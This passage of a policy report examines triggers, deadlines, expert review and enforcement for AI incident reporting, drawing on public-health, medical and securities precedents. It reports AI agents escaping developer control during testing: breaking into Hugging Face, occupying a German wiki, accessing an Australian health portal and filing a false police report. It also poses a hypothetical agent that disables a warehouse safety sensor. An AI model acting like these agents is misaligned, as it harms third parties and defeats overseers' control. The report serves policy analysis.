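The tool caught 96 per cent of the outbreaks that mattered, but almost two-thirds of the notifications would have been unnecessary. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the number of notifications stays low, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading about a harmless one. The same reasoning supports a low threshold for first reports of AI incidents.

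Of the four questions, the one about seriousness produced the least agreement. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later opinion for only 50 per cent of the outbreaks, compared with 58 per cent for unusualness, 81 per cent for international spread and 96 per cent for travel and trade restrictions. Part of the difference arises because the investigator had to predict what the experts could look up. But no public record settles whether an outbreak was serious, as one does for whether a country closed its border.

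The three experts agreed fairly well. Their overall scores had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for graded scores) of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. They used written guidelines and a five-point scale, and they judged outbreaks whose consequences were already known.

### Declaring an international emergency

After notification, WHO's Director-General can convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts, who advise on whether the event is an emergency of international concern. Under the Regulations, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. This closely resembles expert review of an AI incident's seriousness, because the panel applies broad written conditions after the event.

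Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, compared 66 committee statements about nine events with the three conditions. The committees often did not explain which conditions an event had met, and they applied them inconsistently:

- When the committee on the Zika virus recommended declaring an emergency in February 2016, its statement did not mention a risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The same year, the committee on yellow fever stated that there was a risk of international spread and that more international support was needed, but did not recommend a declaration.
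- Gaps in knowledge about the virus helped to make Zika and the 2009 influenza pandemic "extraordinary". The committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which was also a new virus with many unknowns, never called it extraordinary in ten meetings.
- In June 2019, the committee on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda and asked other countries for more money. It still found that the outbreak did not meet all three conditions. A month later, it decided that the outbreak did.

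Mullen and colleagues read only the official statements, so the committees may have had better reasons than they published. The events also differed, so this is weaker evidence than a study in which several people judge the same case. Still, past decisions would have given a country little help in working out what counts as an emergency. Developers would face the same difficulty if an AI review board published verdicts without applying each condition in turn.

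In July 2022, a committee of fifteen experts met to consider a monkeypox outbreak that had reached 72 countries. They could not reach a consensus, with nine opposed to declaring an emergency and six in favor, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022). Two members picked at random would have agreed just under half the time. The Director-General declared an emergency anyway.

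All fifteen had heard the same presentations, so differences in information explain little of the split. The arguments published in WHO (2022) suggest that members were partly answering different questions. Those in favour argued that the outbreak met all three conditions. Some opposing arguments were about the outbreak, such as its low severity and signs that it was levelling off in some countries. Others were that the declaration itself might stigmatise gay men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines, effects that the three conditions don't cover.

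A member of an AI review board could easily consider an incident serious but vote against saying so because the verdict would set off lawsuits or cause a panic. A charter could require the board to decide first whether the event meets the conditions and only then what anyone should do about it.

Countries have since amended the Regulations, effective 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), adds a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". Its conditions include "wide geographical spread" and "substantial" social or economic disruption, which leave a committee plenty of room to disagree. Officials must also now put any cluster of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause through the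 four questions, a change that is easier to apply because they no longer have to identify the disease first.

### Preventable deaths and drug reactions

Doctors reviewing the same medical records disagree even more than public health experts do. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) asked whether better care would have saved patients who died in American veterans' hospitals. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), fourteen internal medicine specialists did 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals, or about three and a half per death.

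The reviewers rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable, similar to the figures in earlier studies, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. But the reliability of the ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reviewers were trained and used a structured form, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low reliability.

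How researchers handle such disagreement can greatly change the result. Hayward and Hofer adjusted for disagreement between reviewers and also asked how long each patient would have lived with the best care. They estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients who died would have survived for three months with good mental function. KFF Health News put the resulting national estimate at 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, while an Institute of Medicine report had estimated 44,000 to 98,000.

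A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), suspected that some reviewers unconsciously wanted to show that hospitals were safer than people thought. The critic also noted that the 6 per cent figure was remarkably close to the 8 per cent in an earlier study, despite the problems with the method. Reviewers can therefore produce similar totals while disagreeing about which patients to count. Similar totals may be enough to estimate how common a harm is, but a reporting duty depends on the judgment in each case.

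Reviewers also find it hard to agree on what caused an individual case. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), two physicians and four pharmacists independently judged 63 suspected drug reactions. They rated the drug's link to each reaction as definite, probable, possible or doubtful, using the usual definitions of those words. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 38 and 63 per cent of the cases, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40.

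More experience does not seem to resolve the disagreement. *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Arimone, Bégaud and Miremont-Salamé, 2005) also found poor agreement among senior French specialists in drug safety. Drug reactions are in some ways easier to judge than a chatbot's contribution to a delusion, because a doctor can stop the drug and see whether the patient improves. Such low agreement helps explain why drug regulators do not wait for the investigator and the sponsor to agree.

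Evidence from large trials is more encouraging, at least for fixed definitions. A Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical evidence) by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) compared classifications by central adjudication committees with those by the doctors at each hospital. Across 47 trials, the estimated treatment effect was on average the same whether researchers used the committee's classifications or the local doctors'.

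The committees and the doctors may still have disagreed about some patients. If a local doctor does not know who received the drug, wrong diagnoses fall about equally on both groups and have little effect on the comparison between them. An AI reporting duty has no second group, so errors would not cancel out in this way. The review does suggest that an expensive panel adds little when local staff can apply a clear definition and have no stake in the answer. A developer's own staff could apply a clear definition to a hospital admission, but they would usually have a stake in the answer.

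### Hindsight and formulas

Reviewers also judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case and did not know the purpose of the study.

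Reviewers' ratings depended on the outcome even when the anaesthetists had done the same things. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

Reviewers can reasonably use hindsight to judge how serious an event was, because its outcome is part of its seriousness. But hindsight can distort their judgement of how dangerous the model was. In the paracetamol case, a panel might underrate the risk to the next customer if it knew the man had recovered, or blame the model too quickly if it knew he had died. Similarly, anyone who now judges OpenAI's response to the warning signs of May and June 2026 knows that its agents later broke into Hugging Face.

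A written formula at least avoids this inconsistency, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared formulas with expert judgement across 136 studies, on questions such as diagnoses, patients' recovery and students' grades. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

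These results favour fixed criteria, with two reservations. First, researchers could test the formulas because they later learned what happened to the patient or student, and many of the formulas came from records of earlier cases. Nobody has a comparable record of AI incidents with known correct verdicts. Second, seriousness depends on values as well as facts, so later events may not show whether a verdict was right.

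Disagreement between formulas and experts is hard to interpret when there is no correct answer to check against. *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Macedo et al., 2005) compared published formulas with an expert panel on 200 suspected drug reactions and found low agreement, with an average kappa of 0.26. The formulas performed especially poorly when the patient's illness or another medicine could also explain the reaction. Most cases of psychological harm linked to a chatbot also have several possible causes, so a formula for assessing them would need careful testing before anyone relied on it.

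### Sorting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database has produced the best-documented attempts to classify AI incidents consistently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of work and more than 750 incidents to describe four persistent difficulties.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. No outsider can say exactly when the faulty parts came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because some of the families' children went into foster care. The editors could count this as one incident or as one for every family.

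A translation system can make the same offensive mistake for any number of users. The editors proposed listing such cases as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms.

YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the combined effect may have harmed society by damaging public debate.

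The editors often lack key facts because they work mostly from news stories and court filings, which seldom explain how a system worked. Even a developer may have lost the relevant logs. To establish causation, someone must also judge what would have happened without the AI system, which no log records.

Several of these are disagreements about what to count, and they arise before anyone has considered severity.

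Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, built a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database, partly to reduce differences between reviewers. According to the database's *CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID*, two people classify each incident independently, others review their work, and staff check a random selection before publication. Some of the scheme's definitions are strict, so reviewers count every reported injury, from a scraped elbow to a lost limb, and record discrimination only on clear evidence.

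Rules like these probably do produce more consistent answers, but partly because they leave out the hard task of judging how severe the harm was. Two reviewers can easily agree that an accident injured six people without considering how badly they were hurt. Many of the scheme's questions also allow the answer "maybe", which is honest when the evidence is thin but would not tell a company whether it had to file a report.

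Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on the definitions, examples and procedures reduced but did not eliminate variation between reviewers, in part because reviewers have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms, such as violations of rights, are particularly difficult because reviewers usually cannot observe them. Paeth and colleagues give no kappa or percentage for agreement, so we cannot tell from their experience whether AI incidents are harder to classify than drug reactions.

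*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) provides a rough measure of agreement between people and a language model. Mylius used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to score the severity of the database's incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same scale. The model first summarised the harms in each incident, then scored them in a separate step without the commentary from the original reports, because that commentary had contributed to errors.

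In spot checks, the model's score differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20 per cent of incidents, and by more for a few. Differences were more common for harms whose scores depend on how a report describes them than for harms that can be counted. If companies have to report everything at level 4 or above, a one-point difference can decide whether they have to report an incident.

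The 20 per cent figure is a preliminary estimate, and newer models may do better. It is also hard to interpret without a correction for chance. If the person and the model each gave the lowest score to 85 per cent of incidents, their scores would match at least 72 per cent of the time even if they assigned them at random. Mylius also did not measure how often two people agree. If two people also differed on 20 per cent of incidents, the model would agree with a human reviewer about as often as a second human would.

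A shared scale also does not settle how to compare different kinds of harm. Mylius does not treat level 3 for privacy as equal to level 3 for physical injury, and Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty when several moderate harms occurred together.

### How to raise agreement

A more detailed written procedure can greatly improve agreement. After their reviewers agreed poorly, Naranjo and colleagues gave them a list of ten questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether it eased when the patient stopped. Each answer added or subtracted points, and the total determined whether the link between drug and reaction was rated definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Some weeks later, the same six people used this scale to reassess the same 63 cases in a new order. Agreement rose to between 83 and 92 per cent, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86.

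A review board's charter could do the same for AI incidents. For delusions linked to chatbots, it could assign points to the answers to questions a panel would ask anyway, such as whether the chatbot introduced the false belief. The board would have to decide how many points to give each answer, and badly chosen points would make its members agree on the wrong verdict. It could first test the scale on old cases and look at those where the score seemed clearly wrong.

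Blinding reviewers to the outcome reduces the effect of hindsight. A board could first judge how dangerous the model's behaviour was from the conversation or logs alone, then learn what happened and judge the harm. This would work for the paracetamol case, but not for the Hugging Face break-in, which is so famous that reviewers would already know what happened.

Using several reviewers also helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

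0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each reviewer is right in 80 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right in about 90 per cent, and a majority of five in about 94 per cent. The gain shrinks if something misleads all the reviewers, such as a shocking outcome or a company's one-sided account. If this happens in 10 per cent of cases, and each reviewer is still right in 80 per cent overall, a majority of three is right in about 87 per cent. If the reviewers always made the same mistakes, three would be no more accurate than one, although their kappa would be 1, meaning perfect agreement.

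Edelstein and colleagues suggest another way to increase agreement, which is to show panel members how their scores compare with the group's average and let them score the case again. This can correct a misreading, but it can also lead a member who noticed something important to defer to the others. A board that uses this method should keep the first set of scores, because only those show how far the members agreed before they influenced one another. It should also choose members with different training and ties to the industry, even though they will probably agree less often than three engineers who once worked at the same company.

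## When the duty to report begins and how it can be enforced

Getting experts to agree takes time, because several people have to read the same file and apply a written procedure. Whether a company can wait for them before reporting depends on the trigger, the fact or finding that creates the duty to report and starts the deadline running.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

California's reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, but the Legislature did not define that word. A developer could date its discovery from when monitoring software raises an alert, when an employee reads the alert, or when its lawyers conclude that the event fits the statute. For the Hugging Face break-in, the possible dates range from late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet, to 19 July, when staff traced an alert to the agents.

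Even the last of those dates is open to dispute. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an alert on the company's own network.

American health privacy rules show how to close this gap. They treat a data breach as discovered on the first day any employee or agent of the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The reporting period could therefore begin with an alert nobody read, or with an engineer who knew of the breach but never told the legal department.

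New York's law has a similar effect, because its 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A court can ask what a reasonable person would have believed on those facts, whatever the developer says it believed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

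Under European data protection law, a company has 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming aware of it. In 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting one late. Twitter's European company said that it had learned of the breach on 7 January 2019, and it filed a report the next day. But staff at its American parent had recognised a probable breach by 3 January and had failed to tell the data protection officer, so the regulator counted from that date. An AI developer with thousands of employees could easily make the same mistake, since the people who read agents' logs rarely file reports.

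### One injury and four deadlines

A hypothetical case shows how much the trigger for reporting matters. Suppose the events happen in March 2027, two months after New York's law takes effect, and the developer is subject to all three sets of rules.

On Monday 1 March, one of the developer's agents, which is supposed to be repairing the developer's own software, gets into the network of a warehouse in Rotterdam and switches off a safety sensor. A robotic loader then breaks a worker's leg, and she spends a week in hospital. The warehouse blames faulty equipment. On 8 March, an engineer at the developer reads a week-old alert and sees that the agent entered a network without permission, but he does not know about the injury. On 15 March, the warehouse writes to the developer to say that someone using its systems switched off the sensor minutes before the accident. The developer's investigators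 confirm this on 22 March.

Suppose the developer uses a fixed criterion covering any hospital admission after an agent exceeds its permissions. By 15 March it has evidence of both facts and can start writing its reports. The New York report is due on 18 March. The Code allows 15 days for serious harm to health, so its report is due on 30 March. The California report is also due on 30 March if the developer discovered the incident when the letter arrived, or on 6 April if a court accepts that the developer discovered it only when it received the investigators' findings. If the agent can still reach other warehouses and someone could die or suffer serious injury, California and New York also require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

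The developer might have had to report the intrusion even earlier. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Code by the law firm act legal, includes cyberattacks among the breaches that a company must report within five days. The developer would then have had until 13 March to report, two days before it heard about the worker. Under the stricter reading, a breach must first cause one of the Act's four harms, so the reporting period would not have begun until the letter arrived.

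If a review board had to decide whether the incident was serious and needed 30 days to do so, a developer that sent it the file on 15 March would get the decision on 14 April. None of these laws provides for such a board, so the last two columns of the table apply the laws' time limits to a hypothetical trigger.

| Time limit | From the warehouse's letter, 15 March | From the verdict, 14 April | From the verdict if the developer refers the case two weeks later, 28 April |
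|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, if danger is imminent | 16 March | 15 April | 29 April |
| New York: 72 hours | 18 March | 17 April | 1 May |
| California: 15 days | 30 March | 29 April | 13 May |
| Code, harm to health: 15 days | 30 March | 29 April | 13 May |

If the reporting duty begins with the experts' verdict, a developer can delay every deadline by two weeks by sending the file two weeks later. This breaks no rule unless the law also limits the time for referral. The 24-hour warning becomes useless, because it would arrive at least a month after the developer learned of the danger.

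If the duty begins with discovery, the deadlines pass before the board has finished, so the developer cannot use the board's verdict to decide whether to file. By 14 April, New York's report would be 27 days overdue and the other two 15 days overdue. The verdict could still influence what happens after a short first notice. A developer that reported under the Code on 30 March would owe its first update by 27 April and could include the verdict in it.

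A legislature could instead set a time limit for each step, such as three days to refer a case and 30 to decide it, and treat the incident as serious if the board missed its deadline. That would prevent indefinite delay, but an authority might still hear about the sensor more than a month after the letter, and other warehouses would have had no warning in the meantime.

### The US securities rule

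Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, the reporting deadline runs from a company's own judgement. A listed company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must decide whether the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing.

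The SEC anticipated that companies might put off deciding whether an incident is material, so the rule requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. If a committee of the company's board makes that decision, the SEC would consider it an unreasonable delay to deliberately postpone the committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. This example closely resembles a slow review board. Rewriting internal procedures during an incident to allow more time would also be an unreasonable delay.

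In practice, several prominent companies filed before they had reached a judgement:

- **Microsoft** found on 12 January 2024 that hackers linked to Russia had got into its corporate email. It filed a week later, stating that the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer.
- **Hewlett Packard Enterprise** made a similar filing the following week, about an intrusion it had learned of some six weeks earlier.
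- **UnitedHealth** filed in February 2024, one day after finding hackers in the systems of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. It had not determined that the attack was likely to be material. The attack went on to disrupt payments across American healthcare and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. He worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for material ones, or material ones for minor ones. He encouraged companies to keep disclosing such incidents voluntarily, but under Item 8.01. A company that later judged one of them material would have four business days from that judgment to file under Item 1.05.

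Companies therefore do not always stay silent when the reporting deadline runs from a judgement that an incident is serious. The SEC's staff recommended something close to the third approach, in which companies give early notice in one place and report a finding of seriousness in another. The early notice was voluntary, though, and listed companies have unusually strong reasons to give it. Their investors can sue over misleading disclosures, and a stolen database or a halted payment system soon becomes public anyway. A privately held AI developer whose agent has left few traces in someone else's network is under less pressure to report.

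The materiality test would also work poorly for AI incidents, because an intrusion that ruined a small charity could be immaterial to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a report was late, or required at all.

In the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known for weeks. A European Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

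Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". People outside OpenAI and the Commission can't judge whether OpenAI's report met that standard without knowing when it was filed. If OpenAI filed only after its public statement, it probably missed the Code's five-day deadline, assuming that deadline applied.

The Act's duty to report may not have applied. Nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so it is doubtful that the incident involved any of the Act's four harms. Someone could argue that occupying a stranger's website damages property, but it would be hard to argue that the damage was serious. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased research model, as most of those that attacked Hugging Face did, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report. Neither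 OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. According to Mission Local, California's law did not cover the incident.

OpenAI may therefore have reported an event it did not have to report. That is a point in favour of vague definitions, since a cautious company may file when in doubt. But the Commission could have made the case far more informative, without revealing a trade secret, by publishing the dates when OpenAI became aware of the takeover and when it filed its report.

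In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this in September, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

No reporting duty clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. California's law probably did not cover the breach, for the same reasons it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's definition might cover unlawful access to health records as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it was written with EU obligations in mind, and the harm was in Australia. Even if California's or the EU's law had required a report, the report would have gone to authorities in Sacramento or Brussels, not to Australia.

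Australia's duty to notify people of serious data breaches applies to the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was the government side, which did not know what had happened. The party that could have explained the breach had no clear duty to report it.

The dates also don't show when OpenAI found out. If it discovered the breach only in September, while searching old logs, a reporting period that starts at discovery would barely have begun, even though three months had passed. A rule could address this by requiring developers to review agents' logs within a set period, so that failing to do so would itself be a violation.

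### When developers see the event and others see the harm

In the warehouse, wiki and Medicare portal cases, the developer may have a record of what its agent did without knowing that anyone was harmed, while the person harmed sees a broken sensor or a strange login and has never heard of the developer. Similarly, Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web.

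One solution is to let other people start the process. California accepts reports from the public, but its emergency office must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others, so a warehouse manager with a good account of the accident has no guarantee that anyone will read it.

The EU has more channels. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for employees and other insiders, and a dedicated channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels are for alleged breaches of the Act, so a pharmacy chain that had noticed only a wrong dosage might not think to use them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement, and under the Act it can alert the AI Office to risks it suspects in a general-purpose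 model. The panel is the closest thing to a review board in the current rules, but its alerts do not start the period within which a company must report.

Employees are often the only people who know about both the event and the decision to keep quiet. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who disclose information to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore affects whistleblowers as well as companies. For example, an engineer who saw agents take over a wiki would have to decide whether that was a catastrophic risk before knowing whether the law protected her.

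SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. An agent's escape from a test environment could appear in such a summary even if it injured no one. But the summary covers risk assessments, so the developer still decides whether an escape was relevant to those assessments.

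### Fair notice and what a court can apply

A reporting duty also needs a definition that a court can enforce. American courts generally refuse to let the government punish someone under a rule that gave no fair notice of what it required. In 2012, the Supreme Court set aside findings that the television networks Fox and ABC had violated indecency rules by airing fleeting swear words and brief nudity. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on such material only after the broadcasts.

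A review board could put a regulator in the same position. If the board decided in May that a new kind of incident was serious, the regulator could demand a report then, but it would have trouble fining the company for not reporting in March. Consistent published rulings would gradually reduce this problem by showing companies what the board considers serious.

Courts can enforce vaguely worded laws. They routinely apply standards such as "reasonable care", often with help from expert witnesses. Enforcement is harder when a penalty depends on which of two sensible readings is correct. California's second category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, may or may not require more than 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. A developer that adopted the narrower reading in good faith would have a strong defence.

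A duty to report is much easier to enforce when it depends on dated acts. Under fixed criteria, a court would ask when the warehouse's letter arrived, whether the worker went to hospital and when the developer filed. If a board reviewed incidents instead, the court could ask whether the developer referred the case within three days, handed over the complete file and reported after the board's verdict. In either system, the judge would not have to decide how serious the incident was.

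An accusation against OpenAI under another part of SB 53 shows the advantage of facts that outsiders can check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that the company had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. Anyone can check whether a document is on a company's website, but the Midas Project could not make the same sort of accusation about incident reports because it cannot see which reports the state has received.

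### What a missed report could cost

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they appear to face no penalty under the statute if they don't.

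The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. The EU can also fine companies that supply incomplete information or refuse to take corrective measures. When the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report, it had not announced any enforcement step over the wiki.

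How a penalty is calculated affects how long a company delays a report. NHTSA's crash-reporting order allows penalties of up to $27,874 for each day of a violation, so the maximum total passes $1 million after 36 days. If a court treats a missing SB 53 report as a single violation, a developer that has already missed the deadline faces no larger penalty for waiting another year.

A fine also deters concealment only if the incident might be discovered. If a concealed incident has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which a large developer could easily consider cheaper than the publicity and lawsuits that might follow a report. The maximum fine would have to be $10 million to have the same expected cost as a certain $1 million fine. Raising the chance of detection would also increase the expected cost, and it would help the authority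 learn about incidents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title of the Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The opening allegations are that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. They do not include missing a deadline to report a critical safety incident.

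The omission is unsurprising, since the state's emergency office had already said the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 could still be used indirectly. Holtzclaw (2026) explains in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. California courts let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a state that relied on that provision would first have to show that the statements concerned a risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which the general law does not require.

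The penalty under the general law is $2,500 per defendant per violation, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities as defendants, so if each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the total would be only $400,000. The state could seek much more if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a separate violation. The state also wants a court order to change how OpenAI works, which may matter more to both sides than the money. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

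Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several incidents that would be hard to bring under SB 53, including the Australian breach and a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

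These suits are a form of review after the event. A judge will hear experts from both sides and apply broad words such as "unfair" and "nuisance" to events that no legislature listed in advance. This could produce a careful account of what went wrong, but probably years too late to serve as a warning. The state also had to subpoena information that a reporting duty might have supplied in August. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The allegation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" is central to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on any of this yet.

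### Under-reporting

The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these events probably fell outside every definition in force, so the number is not evidence that OpenAI broke the reporting rules 80 times. But it shows that a developer can know about many such events without any clear duty to tell an authority.

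Older industries offer better evidence on what happens when organisations judge their own cases. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether hospital staff had reported cases in which independent reviewers found that care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of them. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event was one they were supposed to report. Many of the others were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

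A clearer definition should reduce the first of these problems, but the second is harder to solve. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours when a worker is hospitalized for a work injury. The criterion is simple, and nobody has to judge whether the injury was serious. Yet after the first year, OSHA estimated that employers were failing to report half or more of the severe injuries covered by the rule. It believed that many small employers did not know about the duty and that others chose to ignore it.

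The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one concerns reports inside a hospital and the other concerns reports to a regulator. Together, they suggest that fixed criteria remove one excuse for not reporting, but that people may still fail to report out of ignorance of the law or self-interest. The few frontier developers cannot plausibly claim not to know the law, so self-interest is the greater concern.

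In both examples, officials estimated how many cases went unreported by comparing reports with records made by others, such as patients' files or compensation claims. AI authorities have few such records, but they could sample developers' logs, compare reports with customer complaints, and ask hospitals or security companies to note when AI may have played a part in an incident. Without a second source, a low number of reports could mean that models are safe or that companies are not reporting.

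### Who may see the reports

California weakens other sources of information about incidents by keeping developers' reports confidential. According to CalMatters, the public cannot see the reports, and copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted to remove whatever companies describe as trade secrets. A harmed customer therefore cannot check whether the developer reported the incident, and rival developers cannot learn from it.

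Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a security hole that the company has not yet fixed or contain a patient's conversations with a chatbot. Companies may also write more frankly if their words will not appear in a lawsuit. But these reasons apply mostly to the contents of a report. An authority could still publish a short entry for each report with the type of incident, the company, and the dates of discovery and filing, and withhold the company's name only while disclosing it would create a danger. Outsiders could then at least check whether companies met their deadlines.

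At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official evidence is a report due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' listing *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which shows no earlier report. The report will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which models were involved.
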